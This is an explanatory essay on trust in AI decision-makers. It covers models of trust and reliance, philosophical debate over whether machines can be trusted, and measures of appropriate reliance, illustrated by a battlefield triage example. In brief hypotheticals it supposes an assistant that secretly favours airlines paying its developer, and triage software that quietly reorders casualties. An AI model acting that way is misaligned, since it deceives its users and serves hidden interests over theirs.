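# Trusting AI systems to decide fairly and in line with people's values

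## What it means to trust a machine's decision

Researchers in psychology, engineering, philosophy and law study trust in AI decision-making. People can ask an AI system for advice, or let it decide, on matters such as which patient to treat, whom to hire, who qualifies for public benefits and how to act in combat. These are high-stakes decisions, meaning that errors cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, and experienced people often disagree about the right choice. Some researchers study what makes people trust a system, while others study what would make a system deserve that trust. These questions need separate answers because people have trusted machines that were failing and have refused to use machines that would have helped them.

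### A medic, two casualties and a ranking

Suppose an army medic reaches two wounded soldiers and must choose whom to treat first. One is from her own unit and will almost certainly live if she treats him now. The other, from an allied unit, is closer to death, and treatment may or may not save him. Software on her tablet reads both men's vital signs and ranks the allied soldier first.

She can ask whether the software has estimated the injuries and the chances of survival correctly, whether its ranking treats the two men fairly, and whether it weighs risk, need and loyalty as she would.

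Invented numbers can illustrate how the medical question differs from the question about the medic's own priorities. Suppose that if she treats her comrade first, he will certainly survive and the allied soldier will die. If she treats the allied soldier first, he has a 40 percent chance of surviving, and her comrade has a 70 percent chance of surviving the wait. The first choice saves exactly one life. The second saves 1.1 lives on average, but it may save both men or neither. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), a study that put triage dilemmas to language models, defines risk aversion as a tendency to avoid uncertainty, even when doing so lowers the expected value. A risk-averse medic may well treat her comrade first, while a medic who wants to save as many people as possible on average will treat the allied soldier first, even if both accept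 the same medical estimates.

Hu and colleagues define fairness as treating different people in the same way, so that nobody counts for more because of group membership, identity or past actions. One way to check the software for this is to swap the two men's unit badges, leave their injuries as they are, and see whether the ranking changes.

The medic may not want a ranking that passes this check. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measure affiliation focus, the extent to which someone prioritises patients by their association with his or her own military unit. If the medic's affiliation focus is strong, software that decides as she would puts her comrade first solely because of his badge. Hu and colleagues list fairness beside risk aversion as a decision attribute, a measurable tendency in how someone decides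 hard cases, and they steer models towards low fairness as well as high. That is a reasonable way to describe how people differ, but it does not settle what the medic owes the two men. The allied soldier has no reason to accept second place because she prefers her own unit.

Military researchers have put similar cases to real medics. *In the Moment*, from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, describes the agency's programme investigating whether people delegate high-stakes decisions more willingly to systems aligned with them as individuals. In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's methods in its own trials. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how the researchers first recorded the medics' priorities, such as whether they would treat an injured attacker or a victim first. The medics then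 reviewed the decisions of another "medic" and chose whether they would delegate to it. They learned that it was an AI system only after the exercise, so their answers reflect what they thought of the way it made decisions and reveal little about how they feel towards machines.

### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and delegation

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another's decision because one expects that decision to be competent and well directed. The core of this definition comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other. Trust requires more than taking a risk. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but he does not trust the weather, because the weather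 is not a party to a relationship with him. Trust also requires more than predictability. An employee whose boss always punishes people for bringing bad news can predict the boss very well, but does not trust him and keeps bad news to himself. Triage software that always put officers first would be just as predictable, but a medic would have no more reason to trust it.

For Mayer and colleagues, trust requires that the trusting person see the other party as acting of its own will. Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it.

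Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to the system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic systems, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes more time or effort than the job allows. Similarly, the medic may trust the software but have no free hand for the tablet. People can also rely on a system without trusting it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice. The medic might do so because her orders require her to follow the ranking. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, people act on their trust only when it exceeds the risk they perceive. A medic whose trust in the software never changes might therefore follow it when choosing between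 two broken arms but ignore it when choosing between two chest wounds.

A system is trustworthy when its properties, and those of the people who run it, justify trusting it. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system that didn't deserve it. The system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills made the opposite mistake when they rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust matches a system's actual capabilities. Good calibration also requires judging particular functions separately, since a medic might be right to trust software on blood loss but not on burns.

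Delegation means letting a system make and carry out decisions without approving each one. A medic with forty casualties might delegate ranking them for treatment to software she distrusts, because nobody else is there to do it. Another medic might trust the software completely but delegate nothing, because regulations require her to approve every choice. If she reads each ranking and then follows it, she relies on the software without delegating to it.

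Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the kind of trust the programme is concerned with as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithmic system. Researchers can easily ask medics whether they would delegate a decision, and the question comes close to a real choice. But a medic might say yes because they are exhausted or want to be rid of the decision, without expecting the software to decide well.

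### What people base their trust on

Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three qualities that a person perceives in the other party: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the skill to get results in a particular domain, so they argue that asking whether someone trusts another party always requires specifying what they trust that party to do. Benevolence is goodwill towards the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. Because the model explains trust by what people perceive, a false impression of integrity would produce trust as readily as a true one.

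Someone can have some of the three qualities without the others. Mayer and colleagues imagine a capable manager who shows little integrity toward others but is devoted to one employee and finds resources for him even when this hurts other people. The employee has often seen her goodwill, but he may also wonder how long it will be before she betrays him too. Mayer and colleagues leave open whether he will trust her. Triage software that quietly moved the medic's comrades up the list would put the medic in the employee's position.

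Lee and See adapt this scheme to automation, matching performance with ability, process with integrity, and purpose with benevolence. Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability, predictability and ability, now and in the past. For the triage software, this would include how often its survival estimates have proved correct. Process is how the automation operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Here that would include which vital signs the software uses and how it combines them. Purpose is why the designers developed the automation and whether people are using it as they intended. This would include whether the software was built to save the most lives or to return the most soldiers to duty. The medic's questions can be sorted into the same three categories.

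| The medic's question | Trust between people at work | Trust in automation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the ranking medically sound? | Ability | Performance, and process where the method has to suit the injuries |
| Is it fair to both men? | Integrity | Process |
| Does it weigh risk, need and loyalty as she would? | Integrity | Purpose |

Placing fairness under process is partly an inference. Mayer and colleagues count fairness as part of integrity, and Lee and See match integrity with process but say little about fairness itself. Earlier researchers had named value congruence, the compatibility of one party's values with another's, as a source of trust. Mayer and colleagues treat it as part of integrity, while Lee and See place it under purpose. A change in the definition of benevolence partly explains this difference. In the 1995 model, benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts,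 whereas Lee and See restate it as an alignment of the two parties' intentions.

If trust rests on integrity, the software only has to follow principles that the medic finds acceptable. She may know that she would favour her comrade and still accept, or even prefer, a rule that ignores which unit a patient belongs to. She can then have good grounds to trust software that decides differently from her. If her trust has to rest on shared priorities, every departure from her own choices counts against the software.

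### How much authority, and over whom

How much the medic risks by trusting the software depends on what it is allowed to do. When it only gives advice, it shows her a ranking and she decides. Many experiments use this arrangement, which Raees and Papangelis describe as a human judge with an AI adviser. When it needs her approval to act, it prepares an action, such as an order sending a stretcher team to the allied soldier, and the order goes out once she confirms it. When it acts unsupervised, it sends the team without asking her, and she may find out later. Only unsupervised action is delegation, and it is also what DARPA has in mind. The agency's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the aim as algorithms that people trust to make decisions independently in difficult domains such as battlefield triage.

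The boundaries between advice, approval and delegation blur in practice. Approval protects the casualties only if the medic has the time and information to refuse. If she has only a few seconds for each order, she has nearly delegated the decision. Advice also carries risks. *Not someone, but something* (2025), an essay on trust in medical AI, warns that people may let a system shape their decisions without realising it. Still, less supervision requires more trust. Lee and See describe trust as replacing supervision where direct observation becomes impractical.

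In each arrangement the medic is the user, the person who consults the system or delegates to it. The wounded men are the decision subjects, the people the decision affects. Both analyses of trust concern the user. She is vulnerable because she will have to answer for any death and live with it, but the men may lose their lives through a decision nobody has asked them about.

In ordinary medicine, too, physicians may decide whether to trust an AI system while patients bear most of the risk. *Not someone, but something* describes seeking care as making oneself vulnerable, and trust in care as a form of delegation by the patient. It then cites a large study of physicians, whose willingness to use AI systems depended more on their initial trust than on how well they expected the systems to perform. Similarly, when a recruiter uses screening software, the applicants bear much of the risk. Sometimes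 the person who trusts the system also bears the risk, as when a patient asks a chatbot about her own symptoms. In the military trials, researchers asked medics whether they would delegate, so the results are evidence of what users will accept, but not of what a casualty would have reason to accept.

### Why a good track record is not enough

People can judge many machines mostly by their track record. The user of a spam filter sees its mistakes quickly, they do little harm, and after a month he knows how far to trust it. Mayer and colleagues include this kind of learning in their model. Each time a person takes a risk on someone, the outcome changes that person's view of the other's ability, benevolence and integrity. Learning this way is dangerous when the stakes are high, because a medic may discover a machine's fault only when somebody dies of it.

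Records of grave cases also tend to be short. Suppose the software has handled 100 of them without a serious error. Software with a true error rate of 3 percent would still do that about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). And if the allied soldier dies after the medic follows the ranking, nobody can observe what would have happened had she gone to her comrade first.

Trust is harder to establish when experts disagree, because nobody can count a machine's errors before deciding what an error is. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) calls a decision difficult when it has no right answer and trusted people would choose differently, often in a hurry, with incomplete knowledge and conflicting values. It contrasts such decisions with those of self-driving cars, which developers can check against traffic signs and the rules of the road. The contrast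 is a little too neat, since drivers also meet situations that the rules do not settle, but developers can score much of driving this way. They cannot do the same for triage, or for cyber security, where defenders have to trade the secrecy of data against its integrity and availability. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, a company working on DARPA's In the Moment programme, describes an extension of the work to cyber security.

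Hu and colleagues dealt with the problem by dropping the idea of a single correct answer. In their 62 triage scenarios, an answer scores 1 if it fits the attribute level the researchers set as the target, and 0 otherwise. Going to the comrade first would count as correct for a model set to high risk aversion, but incorrect for the same model set to low risk aversion.

DARPA took a different idea from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about the exact boundary of an organ. Evaluators call an algorithm comparable to a human if, over many trials, its boundaries fall within the spread of those that experts draw. This comparison reveals little in a single triage case, because when experts disagree about how to rank two casualties, either ranking falls within their range. Over many cases, it could expose a pattern in the algorithm's decisions that no trusted medic shows, but it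 could not establish which medic was right.

Turek observes that AI researchers often cite technical measures such as error rate as grounds for trust, while In the Moment focuses on human characteristics such as risk tolerance and rule following. An error rate can help the medic judge whether the software has assessed the two men's injuries correctly. But she can't learn from a record of survivals, however long, whether saving one life for certain is worth more than saving an expected 1.1 lives, or whether it should matter that one of the men is her comrade.

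## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

If the medic cannot judge triage software by its record alone, she has to expect something more of it, for instance that it weighs lives and loyalties as it should. Many philosophers think nobody can sensibly expect this of a machine. In their view, people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a bridge, but cannot trust it.

The argument goes back to Annette Baier, whose 1986 work opened the modern philosophical debate about trust. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* recounts, Baier held that disappointment is the right response when mere reliance fails, while someone whose trust fails can feel betrayed. An alarm clock that doesn't ring disappoints its owner. A friend who promised to wake him and didn't bother betrays him, or at least lets him down. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

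1. Someone who trusts is open to betrayal, while someone who merely relies is open only to disappointment.
2. Only a party that has goodwill, makes commitments or responds to being counted on can betray anyone.
3. AI systems have no goodwill, make no commitments and do not respond to being counted on.
4. Therefore people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who wants to resist it has to reject at least one of them.

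### What it takes to betray someone

Baier argued that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means counting on their goodwill. A person who trusts in this way feels betrayed on discovering that the other acted out of selfishness or indifferent habit. Critics offered counterexamples to this view. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen reports Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Conversely, a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her.

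Karen Jones first argued that when we trust people, we expect them to have goodwill and to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. She later dropped the goodwill requirement. Katherine Hawley based trust on commitments instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch and whose leftovers someone else eats. That person relies on the colleague but has no grounds for complaint if nothing is left one day. If the two have got used to eating together and discuss the next day's lunch, the colleague has arguably made a commitment, and the other person can reasonably expect an apology if there is no food to share.

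These differences matter when the other party is a machine. Software that feels nothing for the medic or the casualties fails Baier's test. Hawley's test is less clear-cut, because a chatbot can write "I will remind you tomorrow" and its user may take that as a promise. To exclude the chatbot, a sceptic has to add that producing the words of a promise is different from taking on an obligation. Jones did not exclude every machine. She wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and she counted firms and government bodies as having wills.

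### Ryan's case against trustworthy AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses these ideas to criticise the European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI, which had proposed that the technology itself should be worthy of trust, as well as the people and organisations around it.

Ryan breaks trust into five parts. The trusting person is confident that the other party will do something, believes it is competent to do so, is vulnerable to what it does, may feel betrayed if it fails, and expects it to act from the right kind of motive. Trust in an AI system can meet the first three conditions. A passenger can be confident that a self-driving car will get her home, the car may be good at driving, and she is vulnerable to what it does. Ryan thinks AI fails the conditions of betrayal and motive, and compares three accounts of trust to show why.

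| Account of trust | What the trusting person expects | Ryan's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | The other party will probably do the task, whatever its motive | AI qualifies, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | The other party will act out of goodwill towards her | AI fails because it has no emotions |
| Normative | The other party will do what it ought to do | AI fails because nobody can hold it responsible for its actions |

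Ryan's argument relies heavily on the claim that the rational account is not an account of trust, because it ignores motives. This will persuade people who already think that trust must be open to betrayal. But someone who thinks of trust as a calculated bet on another party's behaviour could accept everything Ryan says about machines and still conclude that people can trust them.

*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that trust helps people overcome their vulnerability, but only when the other party can respond to being trusted. According to the paper, animals and institutions may be able to do this, but narrow AI systems cannot. Ryan's paper is also about narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks such as detecting insurance fraud. Assistants that converse about almost anything and carry out long tasks don't fit that description well. Their breadth alone does not give them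 feelings or make them answerable for what they do, but it makes it harder to tell whether they can respond to trust. A language model may well change its answer when a user writes that a life depends on it. A sceptic can say that the sentence was only more input, while a defender can point out that people also judge each other's responsiveness largely by what they do.

### Whether machines have enough agency

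*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the dispute over whether AI can be trusted or only relied on. It describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility, and asks how defenders of trust in AI deal with that factor.

Some defenders of trust in AI say that machines have enough agency to be trusted. Starke and colleagues borrow the example of the Berlin key, which nobody can take out of the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps get residents to lock up, they count it as an agent in a minimal sense, and they see no reason to deny that an AI system is one too. Chen argues that AI systems have a derived intentionality because they are products of human intentions. Lewis and Marsh think it is unjustified to assume that only humans can have agency and intentions.

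Durán and Pozzi doubt that minimal agency is enough to meet the expectations that come with trust. The example of the key supports their doubt. Keys share this minimal agency with AI systems, but nobody demands an apology from a key, so minimal agency cannot explain how an AI system's failure could wrong someone.

Kelp and Simion (2025) instead define trustworthiness as a disposition to live up to one's obligations. They argue that AI systems can have obligations, even if they seem to have none, because a system's function can give rise to them. A cancer-detection system, for example, ought to detect cancer. This account explains why we might call one scanner trustworthy and another not. It is less helpful where the function itself is the problem, since a system built to sell patients unnecessary treatment may perform that function perfectly.

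### Trust without betrayal

Even between people, trust may not always carry the risk of betrayal. Parents sometimes leave teenagers in charge of the house, half expecting them to abuse the privilege but hoping the experience will make them more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If the teenagers throw a party, the parents will be disappointed, but they can hardly claim to have been betrayed, because they half expected it.

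Paul Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is relying on another party and believing that it will be dependable. Affective trust adds the expectation that the other party ought to be dependable and will be for that reason. Only affective trust can be betrayed, but Faulkner counts both as genuine trust. If he is right, the medic can have predictive trust in her software without supposing that it cares about anyone, and the sceptical argument applies only to affective trust.

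Nguyen goes further and argues that people can feel betrayed by objects. To trust something, in this sense, is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A walker on a firm path thinks about other things. On a muddy field full of gopher holes, she checks the ground before each step, so she relies on it without trusting it. She is disappointed if the mud gives way, but shocked if the firm path collapses. Nguyen argues that she had made the path part of her own functioning, so its failure feels like the failure of her memory or her hands. Nguyen does not think the ground deserves moral criticism, and presents this unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the trust people place in each other.

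Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude describes well how people treat technology they have stopped noticing. It also describes the crew of the Royal Majesty, who stopped questioning a navigation system that had failed. Trust in this sense can therefore be unjustified, and something other than Nguyen's account has to explain what justifies it. A sceptic may also say that "betrayal" now covers two reactions, the shock when something one relied on fails and the sense of having been wronged, and that Baier's argument concerned only the second.

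Ferrario and colleagues have a similar idea about medical AI. They hold that a physician who begins by checking a system's recommendations starts to trust it when she is ready to rely on it without further checks. Durán and Pozzi question whether this is more than reliance. People rely on light switches for years without checking them, and it is unclear why stopping the checks should turn reliance into trust.

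Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, treats the dispute as a choice of which concept of trust would serve people best. Restricting trust to agents also limits people's ability to distrust machines, a drawback that Viehoff thinks supporters of the restriction have overlooked. A patient who is suspicious of a hospital's chatbot could then say only that she prefers not to rely on it, which is weaker than what she means. Donati, in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, also looks for a middle position, arguing against both dismissing trust in AI as misplaced and holding it to the standards of "genuine" trust.

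If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, people can trust something that is incapable of betraying them. The medic can trust her software in this sense even if Ryan is right that it has no motives. She still needs reasons to think it is both competent and well directed.

### Grounds for thinking a system competent

Every defender of trust in AI whom Durán and Pozzi discuss accepts that the system has to be reliable. Durán and Pozzi urge researchers to deal with reliability before arguing about moral trust. They compare two ways of establishing reliability, one of which is transparency, or revealing how an algorithm reaches its outputs. Transparency may not be enough, because a program may show that it classified a mole as melanoma for being asymmetrical and more than 6 mm across, but that does not prove the classification is correct.

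The other is computational reliabilism, which justifies belief in a system's outputs without examining its inner workings. Its evidence comes from technical tests, the science the system is built on and scrutiny by other researchers. Durán and Pozzi give the example of BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified baricitinib as a candidate for treating COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the system then advised caution in treating those patients. The debate improved the grounds for using the output, although nobody had explained the algorithm.

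Durán and Pozzi see weaknesses here too. A system that is usually right still counts as reliable after it has told one cancer patient that she is healthy, and researchers may have only a few indicators to go on and so give them too much weight. A *Response* to Durán and Jongsma's work on trust in medical AI is harsher, accusing them of conflating distinct technical concepts and ignoring established methods from safety-critical fields.

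Philosophers also disagree about whether a good track record can justify trust in a system that nobody can explain. Baron says it can, given enough sound evidence, while Fan holds that opacity rules out such trust. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

### Trust in the people behind the machine

Makers and operators may direct a system well even if it has no motives. Margit Sutrop concludes that talk of trust in AI is really about the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Sanford Goldberg takes a similar view of designed objects in general. He thinks a person who feels betrayed when her phone fails really feels betrayed by the company that made it.

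Philip Nickel's account is more open to trust in machines. A physician who lets a system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery gives it some of her discretion and expects it to work as it should. Its developers have a duty to make sure it does, and she trusts them through the system.

Nguyen has two objections to reducing trust in objects to trust in their makers. First, makers do not fully understand or control some of the things they build, such as machine learning systems. Second, a climber needs to know whether her rope will hold after years of wear, and the manufacturer's good intentions do not help her judge that. Durán and Pozzi add that developers cannot always foresee how a system that keeps learning will behave.

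People can rely on a rope if it is strong, but trusting an AI assistant also depends on whose interests it serves. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, distinguishes competence trust, which is trust that an assistant can do what it is supposed to do, from alignment trust, which is trust that it will act in line with its user's interests and values.

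Someone who uses an assistant to book flights soon learns whether it gets the dates right, but may never notice that it favours airlines that pay its developer. The developer decides what to train the assistant for, can change its behaviour with an update, and has its own commercial interests. Alignment trust therefore involves trusting the developer, while trust in the assistant's arithmetic need not. In the medic's case, it involves trusting the people who commissioned the software and decided what it was for.

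Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024), in *Relationship Between Trust in the AI Creator and Trust in AI Systems*, ran four randomised experiments on how trust in a creator carries over to its system. Trust carried over more strongly when the creator could steer the system, and less when the user could steer it or when the system was more autonomous.

In these experiments, the connection between people's trust in a system and their trust in its maker grew stronger or weaker with the system's design, which counts against the idea that people simply treat the two as the same. The results also suggest that people look to whoever seems to be in control. That habit is sensible, but it can mislead them. For example, a user who can adjust an assistant's settings may stop thinking about the developer who decided which settings she would get. The experiments show where people's trust comes from, but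 not whether the creators or the systems deserved it.

### Who takes the blame

Suppose the triage software ranks a casualty last because of a fault and he dies. Ryan fears that calling such software trustworthy diverts responsibility from those who developed and used it. Joanna Bryson, whom Durán and Pozzi cite, expects malicious companies to escape liability by pointing to their systems' autonomy or supposed consciousness. DeCamp and Tilburt worry that promoting trust in AI will erode the deeper moral trust that patients place in physicians.

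Nickel's account shows that people can speak of trusting a machine and still hold its developers to their duties. Avoiding the word "trust" does not guarantee that anyone accepts blame, because a company that calls its product merely reliable can still say that nobody could have foreseen the fault. That excuse is weak if the company released the software without adequate tests, or if commanders ordered medics to follow it in untested conditions. Tumminelli, Caltagirone and colleagues (2025) regard trust and trustworthiness as properties of a network in which humans still play a fundamental role. Blame can likewise fall on several people in that network, though legal liability follows separate rules.

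### Whether monitoring destroys trust

Someone who claims to trust a colleague to drive straight home but secretly follows him the whole way does not seem to trust him. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. If this also holds for machines, regulators' demands for both trust and constant oversight conflict.

The conflict is sharpest if trust means an unquestioning attitude. A medic who checks every ranking against her own examination does not trust the software in Nguyen's sense, even if she always agrees with it. But Nguyen means a general disposition not to question, so a medic who occasionally doubts the software can still trust it. Some precautions also seem compatible with trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions parents who lend a teenager the car and take out extra insurance, which limits their losses without monitoring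 the teenager. A medic could likewise trust the software's rankings and keep a paper procedure ready in case the tablet fails.

Part of the case against monitoring people does not apply to machines. People sometimes choose not to check up on a friend out of respect, and a friend who discovers such checks may take offence. Unless software has feelings to hurt, the medic owes it no such restraint, and checking it mainly takes time and attention. She also doesn't have to do all the checking herself. If an independent team reviews the software's past rankings every week and can withdraw it from use, she can stop questioning each ranking during an emergency. Her trust then depends partly on how well that team does this.

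## Knowing when to follow a machine and when to overrule it

A medic who has good reason to think her triage software is competent still has to decide whether to follow each of its rankings, because both she and the software can make mistakes. When its ranking differs from hers, she benefits from it only if she can tell which one is wrong.

### Why more trust is not always better

For years, researchers mostly looked for ways to make people accept more advice from machines. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this goal made sense for machines that hardly ever err, such as programs doing simple algebra, but makes less sense for systems that look for tumours. A physician who would have found a cancer on her own may miss it if an AI system wrongly classifies the scan as clear.

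Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. A medic whose tablet ranks patients for treatment over-relies on it if it ranks a heavily bleeding man last and she passes him by. She under-relies on it if it correctly warns that a man is bleeding internally and she ignores the warning because he is sitting up and talking.

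More trust tends to reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who trusted an AI adviser more were more likely to switch to its advice when it was right, but less likely to keep their own answer when it was wrong. More trust therefore helps only if people have been losing more by ignoring good advice than they would by accepting bad advice.

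It also matters whether she can spot the software's mistakes. Some errors are random, and nobody can tell them apart from correct advice. If all the software's errors were like this, her best policy would be to always follow it if it is more accurate than she is, and always ignore it if it is less accurate. Wang and colleagues took this view in 2008, arguing that users who are right only half the time should always rely on automation that is right 99 percent of the time.

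Other errors are systematic. For instance, the software might misjudge casualties with cold fingers because its pulse sensor works badly on them. A medic who knows this can overrule it for those casualties and follow it for the rest.

### Two ratios and a worked example

An obvious way to measure appropriate reliance is to count how much of the right advice people follow and how much of the wrong advice they reject. Schemmer and colleagues object that this gives people credit for merely agreeing with the machine. If the medic had already decided to treat the man whom the software ranks first, her final choice reveals nothing about how she handles advice. They therefore have people answer twice, once before seeing the advice and once after, and count only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice. Two ratios describe what people do in those cases:

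Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switched from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR means that the person under-relies, and a low RSR that she over-relies.

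Suppose the medic and her software each assess 100 pairs of casualties and predict which man in the pair will deteriorate sooner. The numbers below are invented.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What the medic does after seeing the advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | Keeps her answer | 55 |
| Only the software | 25 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Only the medic | 10 | Holds firm in 6 | 6 |
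| Neither | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 76 |

Her RAIR is 15/25 and her RSR is 6/10, so both are 0.6. She gets 76 percent of the cases right, which is better than the 65 percent she would have reached alone (55 + 10) but worse than the software's 80 percent (55 + 25). If she had always known which of them was right when they disagreed, she would have reached 90 percent. She would still have gotten the last ten cases wrong, because she and the software make the same mistake on them.

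She falls short of the software because she gains 6 cases by rightly resisting it and loses 10 by wrongly ignoring it. Schemmer and colleagues turn this comparison into a general condition. Provided that people do not change answers on which they and the machine agree, they beat the machine only if

RSR × (cases in which only the person is right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases in which only the machine is right).

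Here the left side is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the right side is 0.4 × 25 = 10, so the condition fails. She could not beat the software just by getting better at resisting wrong advice. If she held firm in all ten cases where only she was right, she would only match its 80 percent. If she instead switched in 20 of the 25 cases where only the software was right, she would reach 81 percent.

If the two numbers are reversed, so that only the medic is right in 25 cases and only the software is right in 10, she again scores 76 percent with the same two ratios (55 + 6 + 15). But she would have scored 80 percent without the software. The same way of handling advice improves her decisions when the software is better than she is and makes them worse when it is not.

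The simpler measure would be misleading in the original example. She follows 70 of the 80 right recommendations, which looks excellent, but she had already reached 55 of those answers herself. She also accepts 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations, but in 10 of those cases she had already made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between an error someone makes because of advice and one they would have made anyway.

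They also use the term "appropriate reliance" more strictly than most researchers do, reserving it for cases where a person with advice does better than either the person or the machine would alone. The medic doesn't meet that standard, even though she handles most of the advice well.

Both ratios count all mistakes equally. The medic over-relies in 4 cases and under-relies in 10, but if men die in the 4 and only wait longer in the 10, over-reliance is her bigger problem. The ratios also can only be calculated when there is a right answer, so they don't apply to her choice to favour a comrade. Raees and Papangelis point out a similar gap for generative AI, whose outputs often have no fixed correct version for comparison.

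### How much advice people accept, and which

In many jobs, people see the AI's advice together with the case, so nobody records what their answer was before they saw it. For this situation, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates the quantity of reliance from its quality. Quantity is the share of recommendations a person accepts, and quality is how well she chooses which ones to accept.

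Suppose a system is right in 7 out of 10 yes-or-no decisions, and its user accepts 7 of its recommendations and overrules the other 3. If she accepts the 7 right ones, she gets all 10 decisions right. If she accepts all 3 wrong ones and only 4 of the right ones, she gets 4 right.

If a system is right 70 percent of the time, and a person accepts 70 percent of its advice without being able to tell which advice is right, the person can expect to be right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). More generally, a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong can never expect to beat a system that is better than chance. This weakens the common assumption that a person with the power to override a system will protect others from its failures.

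The distinction also shows why researchers should not judge a remedy by accuracy alone. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who accept half of this system's advice at random and make the right decision half the time. One kind of explanation leads them to accept only 30 percent of the advice, all of it correct. Another kind leads them to accept 90 percent, and the advice they still override is all correct. Both explanations raise their accuracy to 60 percent. But the first makes people better at choosing which advice to accept, even though they still reject much that is correct, while the second only makes them defer more.

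### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when they would have done better to use them. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgment over a human's. Both findings can be true, since someone may prefer an algorithm until she sees it make a mistake.

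Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did. People often do this because they believe the machine is superior to them. The concern is much older than today's AI; Earl Wiener was writing about complacency and air safety in 1981.

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from 136 studies, with 119,358 participants, that compared how people responded to an AI system and to a human doing the same job. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to the AI, by 0.15 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.22). A standard deviation measures how much responses vary from person to person, so with a gap this small, responses to AI and to humans overlapped almost entirely.

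The results also varied widely around the average. In a quarter of them, people preferred the AI by 0.26 standard deviations or more, while in another quarter they preferred the human by at least 0.43. After Li and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies, acceptance of AI was about 0.02 standard deviations higher for each later year of publication.

In the same analysis, people accepted AI less when it carried out actions itself than when it only gave advice, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. They also accepted it less for tasks that involved moral judgment (0.20) or sensitive personal data (0.23), and more when they thought it was more capable than humans (0.48). This evidence suggests that medics would be more reluctant to accept triage software that sends out stretcher teams on its own than software that only reads an X-ray, because the triage software acts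 without approval and its task involves moral judgment.

These figures don't show whether people were right to accept or refuse an algorithm. Someone who turns down a bad algorithm counts as averse, just like someone who turns down a good one. Only 7 of the 287 results came from real-world settings; the rest came from hypothetical scenarios.

Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dunning and colleagues, who found that people tend to over-rely on highly skilled AI agents and under-rely on less skilled ones. This may be because people judge a system as a whole and then stop checking whether each of its answers is right.

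### What explanations do to reliance

Designers often add explanations hoping that users will catch a system's mistakes, but explanations improve reliance only if they help users tell right advice from wrong. The people a decision affects may also be owed an explanation.

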